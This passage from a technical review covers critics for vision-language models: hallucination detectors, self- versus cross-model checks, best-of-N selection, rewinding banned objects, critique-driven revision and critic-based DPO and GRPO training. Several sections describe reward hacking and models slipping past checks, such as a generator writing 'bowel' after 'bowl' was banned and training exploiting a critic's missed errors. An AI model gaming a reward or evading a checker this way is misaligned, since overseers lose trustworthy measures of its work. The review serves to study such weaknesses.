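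Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors were relying on an object's position in the caption. In one test they deleted the sentences before the object, which moved it nearer the start. In another they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept it in roughly the same place. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained 93% of the drop in risk score for SVAR and 98% for PAS, two detectors that measure the generator's attention. Both worked almost as well when a grey image replaced the real one. When the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions and both detectors fell to near chance. They had mostly learned where errors tend to occur, so they would be poor at detecting a hallucination in the first sentence.

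Other detectors relied more on the image, and combining all seven with word position raised the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-13B from 0.83 to 0.89. Even the weaker detectors helped, because they caught different errors.

Chen and colleagues didn't test CLOSE, but its drift signal has a similar weakness. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this signal hardly separates real from hallucinated objects that appear at the same point in a caption. CLOSE as a whole should be less vulnerable, since most of the weight is on the self-check, which processes the image anew. Testing CLOSE on captions that start with the small objects would show whether it is.

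### Whether another model makes the same mistakes

The most thorough comparison of self-checks with checks by other models covers text tasks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much a critic helps by

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

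If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the critic accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the critic came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a self-check because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

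VLMs seem to have a similar bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every VLM tested favoured its own outputs when scoring, although GPT-4o did so only slightly. Models based on Qwen also favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings.

A critic from another family therefore looks like the better choice, but its errors may still resemble those of other VLMs. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives an example. Its critics compared generated images with a text prompt rather than a source image, but they had to notice the same kinds of visual mistakes.

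For each of 398 prompts, a VLM picked the best of 16 images from a text-to-image model. People and several critics then judged this image and a single image from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as a laptop to the left of a pizza, the trained model was ahead by these margins:

| Judged by | First check (percentage points) | Second check (percentage points) |
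|---|---|---|
| People | 37 | 39 |
| Idefics3-8B | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.3 | 10.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Idefics3-8B were both lenient towards the images picked by the VLM, InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's leniency could be due to the Qwen3 language model it shares with InternVL3.5-8B, but Idefics3-8B comes from another group and uses Llama 3.1. Across all the prompts, Idefics3-8B accepted 32% to 36% of the picked images that people considered wrong, compared with 10% to 18% of the wrong images from the trained model. A Qwen critic four times as large did about the same.

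Bhatnagar attributes this to the selection. The first VLM had preferred each picked image to 15 others, so any mistakes left in it tended to be ones that VLMs overlook. The same should apply when a developer filters outputs with one VLM and checks what remains with a second. The second VLM's accuracy on random outputs will probably overstate how much it helps.

A critic based on an object detector erred in the opposite direction. It rejected 21% of the correct picked images but 10% of the correct images from the trained model, so it overstated the trained model's lead. The reward used to train that model also relied on a detector and the same colour classifier as the critic. Replacing the critic's colour classifier reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

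### How much a second critic adds

Suppose two critics each miss 30% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 9% of errors get through. If the misses have a correlation $\phi$, the share is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \phi\,m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the share that each critic misses:

| Correlation | Errors that both critics miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
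| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 30% |

Bhatnagar's results allow a rough estimate of how strongly the errors of two very different critics are correlated. Of the picked images that people considered wrong in the first check, the detector accepted 13.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 34.7%, and both accepted 11.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have accepted only about 4.7%. The correlation is about 0.38, but this estimate depends on fewer than 20 images that the detector wrongly accepted.

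Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same average correlation, 0.39, among nine language models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

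where $k$ is the number of critics and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, two such critics are worth 1.44 votes, and no number of them would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

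Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A panel can be more useful when the aim is to predict disagreement among people, as it was for the committee that Ehsan and colleagues entered in SHROOM-Visions.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes a limit that adding more critics of the same kind can't overcome. If 10% of a generator's claims are wrong and a family of critics can't detect a fifth of those errors, at least 2% of all the claims will be undetected errors, however many of those critics check them. Getting below 2% requires something those critics lack, such as other evidence, tools or training data.

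Choosing a different company's model may not be enough. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average from 0.39 to 0.46. Lu and colleagues found a clear benefit from changing family, but they compared critics with the generator rather than with one another.

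Changing what the critic receives or does looks more promising than using a different model. Adding a text reader or an object detector, or providing a rendering instead of the code, can give even the same model new information. *VeriHarness* (2026), which covers checking on long tasks, explains that several attempts at the same task reveal where the answers disagree, and that a targeted lookup or recalculation can then supply evidence that all of them lacked. Jin and colleagues' narrow visual question works in a similar way.

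None of these differences guarantees independent errors, so it makes sense to measure how strongly the two critics' errors correlate before adding the second critic. Kohli's estimate of the number of independent votes stabilized after about 200 labelled examples. For visual critics, those examples should come from outputs that the first critic has accepted, since these are the ones the second critic would have to check.

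## Using the critic while the generator is answering

A developer can use a critic to improve an answer before anyone reads it, without retraining the generator. The simplest way is to generate several answers and keep the one the critic scores highest. The critic can also interrupt the generator mid-sentence, or comment on a finished answer so that the generator can revise it. A single score is enough for choosing between answers, but to interrupt, the critic must judge a single word, and revision works best when the critic describes what is wrong.

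### Choosing the best of several outputs

This method, usually called *best-of-N selection*, has three steps:

1. The generator writes N answers to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The critic scores each answer.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

The critic can be a simple scoring function or a VLM acting as a judge, as the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) explains. For the apple photograph, the generator might write "five apples and a banana", "four apples" and "three apples", and a good critic would pick the last.

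Selection can't help if every answer is wrong. If each answer were right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of having at least one right answer would be

$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 16$, that is over 99%. Real generators do much worse because they repeat their mistakes. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured this on MMLU-Pro, a text-only multiple-choice test, with 16 answers per question from the language model Gemma 2 9B. A single answer was right 52.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 73.2% of the questions. The best critic picked a right answer for 64.6%, a little over half of the possible gain. Choosing the most common answer was right for 55.0%. With four answers per question, the critic had already reached 60.2%, which was most of its gain.

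For questions about images, the choice among similar critics may make little difference. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 16 answers to each question in four visual benchmarks, and critics that score reasoning step by step each picked the answer they rated best. The paper's new critic averaged 53.05%, the runner-up 52.35% and a standard version 52.24%.

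A critic can also be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) describes an untrained critic that rated each of eight answers to a question on its steps, its logic and its match with the image. Right answers scored 0.713 on average and wrong ones 0.687. Answers with a perfect score were right 40% of the time, compared with about 37% for all the answers the critic rated. The task was hard, because the critic rated only questions on which fewer than five of the eight answers agreed. Still, agreement was a much better guide to accuracy in this experiment. When all eight answers were the same, they were right 90.2% of the time.

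The critic may give the highest score to the answer whose errors it is worst at detecting, as Bhatnagar found with images picked by a VLM. Generating more answers gives the critic more chances to choose one whose errors it misses.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, apply selection to one phrase at a time. They found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates most at the start of a phrase, where it often introduces something new. Their system tries several likely first words, completes the phrase for each, and has a small critic score the results. If the best score passes a threshold, the system moves on. Otherwise it adjusts a penalty meant to suppress hallucinations, tries again, and keeps the best phrase it has found. The critic is a CLIP model trained on LLaVA's own judgments, because having LLaVA judge every phrase would be too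 slow.

Selection can also come before correction. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025) picks the best caption and then refines its weak parts.

### Rewinding when a wrong object appears

A wrong object can lead to more errors. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the next sentence may describe its collar. *Rewinding* deletes the wrong object as soon as the critic flags it, so the generator can't add details about it.

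In *Generate, but Verify* (2025), the generator itself produces a marker to flag phrases as unreliable. When the probability of that marker passes a threshold, the system backtracks and retries with more randomness or a reworded prompt. If this keeps failing, it backtracks further, to the last punctuation mark. After a fixed number of attempts, it returns the text with a warning that it found a hallucination it couldn't correct.

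Yang and colleagues and Wang and Lai ban the rejected object instead of relying on a new attempt to avoid it. CLOSE, Wang and Lai's method, works as follows:

1. The generator writes until it completes the name of an object that it hasn't mentioned before.
2. The system estimates the risk that the object is a hallucination, using the self-check and the generator's hidden states.
3. If the risk is below a threshold, the generator carries on. The threshold depends on the share of mentions that the developer wants to reject, such as 20%.
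4. If the risk is above the threshold, the system deletes the word, bans all its listed spellings, and lets the generator continue from the text before it.
5. If the system rejects something else in the same sentence, it goes back to the start of the noun phrase. On the fifth rejection it cuts the sentence short or deletes it.

In one caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B started to mention a handbag that wasn't in the picture. After the rewind, it wrote about cups on the table, which were real. It then added that "the bottles are scattered around the table", although only one bottle was visible. CLOSE let this through because it checks only whether an object is present.

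Generators also get around the ban. When "bowl" was banned, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "bowel". CLOSE therefore has a table of misspellings, synonyms and more specific words that trigger the same rewind. With the table, 5 captions of development images mentioned a rejected object again, down from 49 without it.

### The price of rewinding

The original LLaVA-1.5-7B captions for 500 MSCOCO photographs mentioned 1,232 real objects and 431 hallucinated ones. CLOSE removed most of the hallucinations, but the cost rose steeply with the share of mentions it rejected:

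| Target share rejected | Hallucinated objects left | Real objects lost | Extra real objects lost per extra hallucination removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 0 | – |
| 20% | 183 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 92 | 144 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 35 | 276 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 19 | 412 | 8.5 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. At 20%, CLOSE removes about five hallucinations for every real object it loses. Going from 40% to 50% removes only 16 more hallucinations and loses another 136 real objects. The 20% setting seems best for ordinary captions, though a stricter one could make sense if an invented object does much more harm than a missing one.

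Several methods have results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, the benchmark of image descriptions:

| Method | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Real objects in the image that the text covers |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 7.7–7.8% | 51.0–51.7% |
| *Generate, but Verify*, lenient | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| *Generate, but Verify*, strict | 4.0% | 26.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, keeping 90% of real objects | 4.4% | 50.8% |
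| Zhang and colleagues, phrase by phrase | 3.9% | 48.2% |
| CLOSE, rejecting 20% | 2.2% | 50.3% |
| CLOSE, rejecting 50% | 0.5% | 35.5% |

CLOSE has the best results at similar coverage, and it adds fairly little time. It made LLaVA-1.5-7B take 18% to 20% longer on the MSCOCO photographs, while Yang and colleagues report that their method takes 61% longer than ordinary generation.

The scores probably overstate the improvement, however, because CLOSE checks the same list of objects that the benchmark counts. In one caption by Qwen3-VL-8B, CLOSE rejected a toaster, then an oven, then a microwave. The generator then wrote "blender", which wasn't in the image either but wasn't on the list. Wang and Lai measured this effect on 500 AMBER images, using Claude Opus 5.5 to judge every noun. CLOSE removed all the hallucinations on the list, but the number not on the list rose from 153 to 210. With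 a much larger vocabulary, the total fell from 312 to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects.

Rewinding of this kind also does nothing about wrong colours, positions or omissions.

### Sending back a critique

A critic that describes errors can have the generator fix them. Liu and colleagues do this with Visual-ERM:

1. The generator writes code for a chart, and a program renders it.
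2. Visual-ERM compares the rendering with the source image and lists the differences.
3. If the resulting score is too low, the generator receives the source image, its code and the list, and writes a new version.
4. The loop repeats until the score is high enough or the rounds run out.

They tested this on ChartMimic, a benchmark that asks for code that either reproduces a chart or draws a new one in the same style. The generator was Qwen3-VL-8B, with three rounds of revision:

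| Revision | Reproducing a chart | New chart, same style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 71.6 | 69.6 |
| With its own critique | 61.9 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| With Visual-ERM's critique | 75.6 | 79.5 | 77.6 |

The generator's output got worse when it revised using its own critique. Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 of only 0.05 at listing the differences between pictures, so its critiques must have missed most of the real problems, and they may have led it to change parts that were already right.

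Liu and colleagues varied the number of rounds only for a version of the generator they had already trained with Visual-ERM. Its average rose from 78.0 without revision to 79.2 after two rounds and 81.1 after three, then fell to 80.7 after four. Some of the improvement may come from fixing code that didn't run. For new charts in the same style, the share of programs that ran rose from 91.5% to 94.7% after three rounds.

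Stronger generators can sometimes use their own critiques to improve their output. In *VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), VLMs redrew pictures as SVG code, listed the differences between the rendering and the original, and revised the code. Claude and GLM-4.5V improved with the first revision. GPT-4o had trouble with the first revision but improved in later rounds.

But revision seems to add little once the generator has good tools. On everyday images, Claude 4 Opus scored 37.5 by itself and 54.1 with tools that supplied the location, shape and text of objects. The full system, which also revises its answers, scored 54.2.

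### Making smaller repairs

Rewriting a whole program to fix one label can break something else. In *Figures as Programs*, the critic receives both the code and the picture, and the generator edits only the element that the critic flags. The system draws figures from the text of a scientific paper, so the critic has no source image to compare against and checks for defects such as overlapping text.

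Each part of the figure gets up to three rounds of repair. If a defect remains, the system reports it to the agent that arranges the larger blocks, which has more room to move things.

A VLM judge scored the full system 8.38 out of 10 on a sample of figures, compared with 7.86 without this repair loop. Rendering quality improved the most (0.89 points) and content the least (0.16).

Removing the critic's checklist of known defects while keeping the loop lowered the score to 4.43. The paper cites this as evidence that the checklist is useful, but 4.43 is also far below the score with no repairs, so if the result is reliable, a critic without the checklist made the figures much worse.

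Alqahtani and colleagues try to limit such damage with their prompts for revising descriptions. The critic has to look for remaining hallucinations and for correct details that an earlier rewrite removed. It can also reply that it found no critical issues. The prompt for the next revision warns that the feedback may be wrong and tells the model to rely on the image. These precautions seem sensible, but the paper's judged experiments didn't use this part of the system, so they don't show whether it helps.

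### The TikZ study: revising with an unreliable critic

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of revision. It covers 100 tasks in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams and pictures. Each task gives the generator a program and an instruction to change the drawing, such as removing a shark's teeth. Because the correct result differs from the source image, the critic has to check that the generator followed the instruction.

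The generators were Qwen3-VL-30B and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Reux and colleagues tested six kinds of critic:

- Three simple critics prompted a VLM with the code before and after the edit, the two pictures, or both.
- A property critic listed what the new picture should show and checked each property separately.
- An agentic critic wrote Python code to examine the picture more closely.
- A tool-based critic wrote a test out of ready-made checks, such as whether a circle is blue.

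They also used two artificial critics for comparison. One always replied that the generator hadn't applied the change and should do so. The other gave only a score, based on how closely the picture resembled results that people had rated as perfect.

There were 20 pairings of generator and critic. Each pairing attempted every task three times, with up to five rounds per attempt, and an attempt ended early if the critic gave a perfect score. This produced 15,345 drawings, many of them duplicates. Eight people gave 4,289 ratings, from 1 (not applied at all) to 5 (perfectly applied), covering 3,907 distinct drawings. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, although most drawings had only one rating.

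### Accepting too readily

Reux and colleagues count a drawing as correct only if it was rated 5. Their positive class is "correct", so precision here is the share of accepted drawings that were perfect, and recall is the share of perfect drawings that the critic accepted. These are the results for critics based on Gemini, at the score threshold that gave each the best F1:

| Critic | Gemini's drawings: precision / recall | Qwen's drawings: precision / recall |
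|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.53 / 0.94 |
| Pictures only | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.92 |
| Code and pictures | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Property | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.48 / 0.72 |
| Agentic | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.94 |
| Tool-based | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.57 |

The critics accepted nearly all of Gemini's perfect drawings, but 24% to 40% of the drawings they accepted had something wrong. Qwen was a much worse critic. When it checked its own drawings, 65% to 72% of those it accepted had something wrong.

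The highest F1 was 0.815, for the critic that received both code and pictures. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a critic can get a fairly high F1 by accepting everything. The tool-based critic did this on Gemini's drawings, where its best F1, 0.75, came with a threshold of zero.

More elaborate critics did no better than simple ones. The agentic critic matched the simple critic that was given code and pictures on Gemini's drawings but was clearly worse on Qwen's. The property critic gave fewer perfect scores but was less accurate overall. The tool-based critic's scores had almost no correlation (0.003) with people's ratings of Gemini's drawings. That critic can test only what its ready-made checks cover. The property critic may have the same problem as critics that split a description into claims, since a mistake in the list of properties affects everything that follows.

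Accepting too readily is especially harmful in a loop, because the loop ends once the critic accepts an output. If the generator is asked to remove a shark's teeth but removes its fins instead, and the critic accepts the result in the first round, no later round can correct the error. A critic that detects the error but describes it badly at least leads to another attempt.

### Gains for the weak and the strong generator

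The number of perfect drawings out of 100 depended on both the generator and the feedback:

| Feedback | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 20–24 | About 75 |
| Best simple critics using Gemini | 33–36 | About 77 |
| "Not applied, please apply it" every time | 28–30 | Fewer than before |
| Score from known perfect results | 28–30 | Up to 85 |

Detailed feedback from Gemini helped Qwen considerably. Qwen's own feedback helped it only about as much as the fixed sentence, so its self-critique may have helped mainly by giving it extra attempts.

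With its best ordinary critic, Gemini produced only about two more perfect drawings, or five more according to the paper's abstract. It did much better with the critic that based its score on known perfect results, even though that critic gave no advice. Gemini apparently benefited more from a signal to stop than from advice on what to fix. However, developers can't use that critic for new tasks because it needs examples of the correct result.

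The fixed sentence hurt Gemini because most of its first drawings were already perfect. Each false alarm told it to change a drawing that needed no changes. A simple model of one round shows why the same critic can help a weak generator much more than a strong one:

$$\text{change in share correct} = (1-c)\,r\,g - c\,f\,d$$

Here $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct before the round. For wrong outputs, $r$ is the share that the critic flags, and $g$ is the chance that revision fixes a flagged one. For correct outputs, $f$ is the share that the critic flags, and $d$ is the chance that revision makes a flagged one wrong.

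Suppose the critic flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, and that $g$ and $d$ are both 30%. A generator that starts at 22% correct gains about 13 percentage points, while one that starts at 75% gains about 2. If the critic flagged everything, as the fixed sentence does, the second generator would lose 15 points. These rates are invented, and real generators won't have the same $g$ and $d$, but the pattern resembles the study's results.

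One safeguard would be to keep the earlier version and return it if the revision scores lower. This would prevent some of the damage from false alarms, but it wouldn't help with an error that the critic misses in both versions.

### Feedback that led to a perfect result

To find out why some revisions worked, Reux and colleagues examined 138 cases, each with a drawing, the critic's feedback and the next drawing. The quality didn't change in most cases. The generator often ignored the feedback or made changes that didn't matter, such as reformatting the code or shifting the entire picture. This was mainly because Qwen couldn't apply the feedback correctly.

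Some of the feedback was wrong, either because the critic described something that wasn't in the picture or because it misunderstood the instruction. Correct feedback could fail too. The feedback that led to perfect drawings had most or all of four properties, illustrated here with the shark whose fins disappeared instead of its teeth:

- **Precise.** It says exactly what is wrong and where, such as "the teeth are still in the mouth", not "the shark looks wrong".
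- **Guiding.** It says what to do, such as deleting the white triangles in the mouth.
- **Complete.** It covers every necessary correction, so it also asks for the fins back.
- **Tied to the instruction.** It keeps to the request to remove the teeth and doesn't drift into general criticism of the drawing.

Reux and colleagues identified these properties by reading the cases and did not run an experiment that added or removed each property. It is therefore unclear how much each one contributes, or whether the easier tasks led to both better feedback and better drawings.

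## Using the critic to train the generator

Correcting answers one at a time leaves the generator unchanged, so it will probably make the same kind of mistake on the next image. Developers can instead use the critic to train the generator. The critic can help build preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same input, and the generator learns to favour the better answers. Alternatively, the critic can score new answers that the generator writes during training, with the score serving as the reward.

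Preference pairs are easier to control because people can inspect them before training starts. A reward is more informative because it scores what the generator currently writes, but the generator can then learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

### Building preference pairs

A critic's report can turn a single answer into a preference pair, with a corrected version as the better answer and the original as the worse one. For example, if the generator writes "There are five apples and a banana" about an image of three apples, the critic reports the wrong count and the nonexistent banana, and a model rewrites the sentence as "There are three apples". The critic can also sort several answers from the same generator into those with hallucinations and those without.

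False alarms do fairly little harm here, since they mostly discard usable answers. Missed errors matter more. If the "better" answer still mentions a banana that isn't in the image, training may make the generator more likely to mention one.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) guards against this by training a classifier to recognise hallucinated answers and using only clean ones as the preferred answer in each pair. The generator produces the answers, and DPO is run repeatedly. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average hallucination rate by 79.5% on Object HalBench, which counts invented objects in descriptions, and its rate on MMHal by 50.8%. Using the generator's own answers probably helps because DPO changes the probabilities of the specific answers in its pairs, so it achieves little if the worse answers contain mistakes that this generator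 would never make.

Alqahtani and colleagues had two VLMs check 8,386 previously released pairs of answers. A pair passed if either VLM agreed that the better answer was clearly more faithful to the image, kept the essential content and added no important hallucination. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote most of the better answers that failed, and another VLM checked the rewrites. The two VLMs rejected 568 pairs when given only instructions, and 244 of these returned to the dataset after repair. They rejected 1,254 when also given two worked examples, and 746 of those returned.

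### The severity margin

DPO compares the generator with a frozen copy from before training. Let $y^+$ be the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one. The quantity that matters is

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the generator now gives an answer, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability. $\Delta$ starts at zero and grows as the better answer gains on the worse one. Standard DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Alqahtani and colleagues subtract a margin that depends on severity:

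$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda \bar{S}]\big)$$

$\bar{S}$ is the average severity of the errors in the worse answer, divided by 3 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The more severe the errors, the larger $\Delta$ must be to reach the same loss.

With the paper's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the margin inside $\sigma$ is only 0.05 for an answer whose errors are all major ($\bar{S} = 1$). At the start of training, this raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.718 and makes the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ 2.5% larger than in standard DPO. The increase in the gradient never exceeds about 5%. A larger $\lambda$ would better test whether severity helps.

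LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained in four ways. One, labeled "severity weights" in the table, uses an older method that weights the worse answer's log-probability by its severity.

| Training | Captions with a hallucinated object (Object HalBench) | Answers with a hallucination (AMBER) | Real objects covered (AMBER) | F1 on adversarial POPE questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 84.2 |
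| Standard DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% | 83.9 |
| Severity weights | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 83.9 |
| Severity margin, instructions only | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% | 83.9 |
| Severity margin, two worked examples | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% | – |

All four versions hallucinate much less, but standard DPO gets nearly all of the benefit. The margin versions also used different pairs, and each version had only one training run, so the 1.7-point lead on Object HalBench is weak evidence that the margin helps.

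The worked examples seem to have made things worse, although they led to stricter checking. The repairs may be the cause. They make up about 9% of the pairs in the version with worked examples and 3% in the other. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the repairs, so some may contain the mistakes that training should remove.

Training didn't make the generator better at recognising objects. On POPE, its precision rose slightly but its recall fell, so it missed more of the objects that were present. Coverage on AMBER fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from greater caution.

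### Turning a list of errors into a reward

Liu and colleagues use the second method, with Visual-ERM as the critic. The generator writes eight versions of the code for each picture, and a program renders them. For each rendering, the critic's severity scores $s_k$ (from 1 to 3) add up to

$$S = \sum_k s_k$$

A higher total means a worse rendering, so the formula turns it around and scales it:

$$r = r_{\text{render}} + \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{S}{S_{\max} + \epsilon},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

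$r_{\text{render}}$ is 1 if the code runs and 0 otherwise. $S_{\max}$ is the largest total for that kind of picture in the current training batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The clip function keeps the second term between 0 and 1. Code that doesn't run also gets 0 for the second term.

Suppose the generator writes four versions of a chart, and the largest total in the batch is 12, from some other chart:

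| Version | Severities | Total | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 2.00 | +0.75 |
| B | 2, 1 | 3 | 1.75 | +0.50 |
| C | 3, 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 1.25 | 0 |
| D | Code doesn't run | – | 0 | −1.25 |

GRPO makes A and B more likely and D less likely. It leaves C alone despite C's two severe errors, because D lowers the average so much. Once the generator has learned to write code that runs, GRPO can make C less likely too. If D ran and had a total of 12, its reward would be 1.00, the average would be 1.50, and C would be 0.25 below it. Liu and colleagues do report that training first teaches the generator to avoid rendering failures and then improves the details. On tables, removing $r_{\text{render}}$ lowered the average test score only from 79.5 to 79.0.

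This method doesn't need the correct code, only source images. They used about 11,000 for charts, 40,000 for tables and 10,000 for SVG drawings.

### Training on TEDS, DINO and Visual-ERM

Liu and colleagues also trained generators on two scores that can miss serious errors: TEDS, which compares markup, and DINO similarity, which compares images. They tested two generators, Qwen3-VL-8B and VinciCoder-8B, which other researchers had already fine-tuned to write code from pictures. The scores below are averages on separate benchmarks:

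| Reward | Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | Charts, VinciCoder-8B | Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | SVG, VinciCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.6 | 67.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| TEDS | – | – | 74.8 | – |
| DINO | 76.1 | 72.5 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM is the only reward that helped in every column. On charts, DINO achieved more than three quarters of Visual-ERM's gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only half of it for VinciCoder-8B. This is probably because VinciCoder-8B already gets the general appearance right, so its remaining errors are mostly small ones that DINO hardly detects. DINO made results much worse on tables, where exact text matters most.

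Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of TEDS and DINO to reward hacking, but the evidence is mixed. The DINO reward levelled off during chart training, but the generator's benchmark score rose by 6.5 points, so it had mostly learned something useful. With TEDS, the reward kept rising during training, but the generator's TEDS score on the test tables rose by only 0.3 points. A generator that had learned to exploit TEDS should have scored well on the test tables too. Poor generalisation from the training tables would explain this result better.

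Visual-ERM works as a reward even though its F1 for finding errors is only about 0.42, because GRPO needs far less than a complete list of errors. GRPO compares answers to the same picture, so an error that the critic misses in all eight versions doesn't affect their ranking. The generator won't learn to fix that error, but it can still learn from the others. Random mistakes by the critic also tend to cancel out over thousands of pictures.

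A more accurate critic still seems to help. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator on tables, its average rose by 1.8 points with a critic trained only on tables and by 2.7 points with the full critic, which had a slightly higher F1 on tables. Training on any of the three kinds of picture barely changed the generator's average on five general benchmarks, which started at 78.3 and ended between 78.1 and 78.5.

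For image descriptions, *VES-RFT* (Hou, Li and colleagues) combines two rewards. One automatically checks the objects that the generator mentions against the image. The other compares the generator's uncertainty with and without the image, to encourage it to rely on the image. The first reward is necessary because an image can also make a model more certain of something false. On LLaVA-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by 12.8 points, and POPE accuracy rose by 4.9 points. The POPE gain is encouraging because the DPO versions above made no progress on that benchmark.

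### Learning to correct visual differences

A generator can also learn to do some of the critic's work. *VisRefiner* (Deng, Yao and Zhang, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter VLM to turn screenshots of web pages into code. In the first stage, the model receives the target screenshot, some faulty code and a screenshot of the page that code produces, and it has to correct the code. This stage uses about 20,000 examples made from 7,000 pages. Some contain deliberate changes to colour, layout, alignment, components, images or text, and others contain mistakes made by an earlier version of the model.

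The second stage uses GRPO on 400 pages. The model writes a page, then writes eight revisions of it. The reward compares each revision with the first attempt:

- The model loses 1 point if the code is invalid.
- It gains 1 point if the revision is closer to the screenshot, as measured by CLIP similarity.
- It also gains the share of the remaining difference that the revision removed, $(s_1 - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the similarities before and after. If the similarity didn't improve, this part is 0.

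A revision that raises the similarity from 0.80 to 0.90 earns 1.5 points. One that raises it only to 0.81 still earns 1.05, so most of the reward is for making any improvement.

On the paper's own test pages, the model's average score was:

| Training | First attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5 |
| GRPO only | 88.0 |
| Correcting code only | 90.8 |
| Correcting code, then GRPO | 92.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first stage and appears even when the model writes a page in one attempt. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to correct visual differences improves ordinary generation. This is plausible, but the first stage also shows the model 7,000 pages with their correct code. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only to write those pages from their screenshots, so it is hard to tell how much learning to correct differences contributed.

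The trained model became better at revising. One revision raised its score from 92.0 to 92.5 but lowered the original model's from 87.5 to 86.8. Further revisions made little difference on average.

### Exploits in image-to-code training

*Reward hacking* means raising the score from a training signal without doing the intended task better. It can happen even when the generator has no information about the critic. If one of eight charts gets a higher score because the critic missed its errors, GRPO makes the generator more likely to produce charts like it, and the critic keeps rewarding them.

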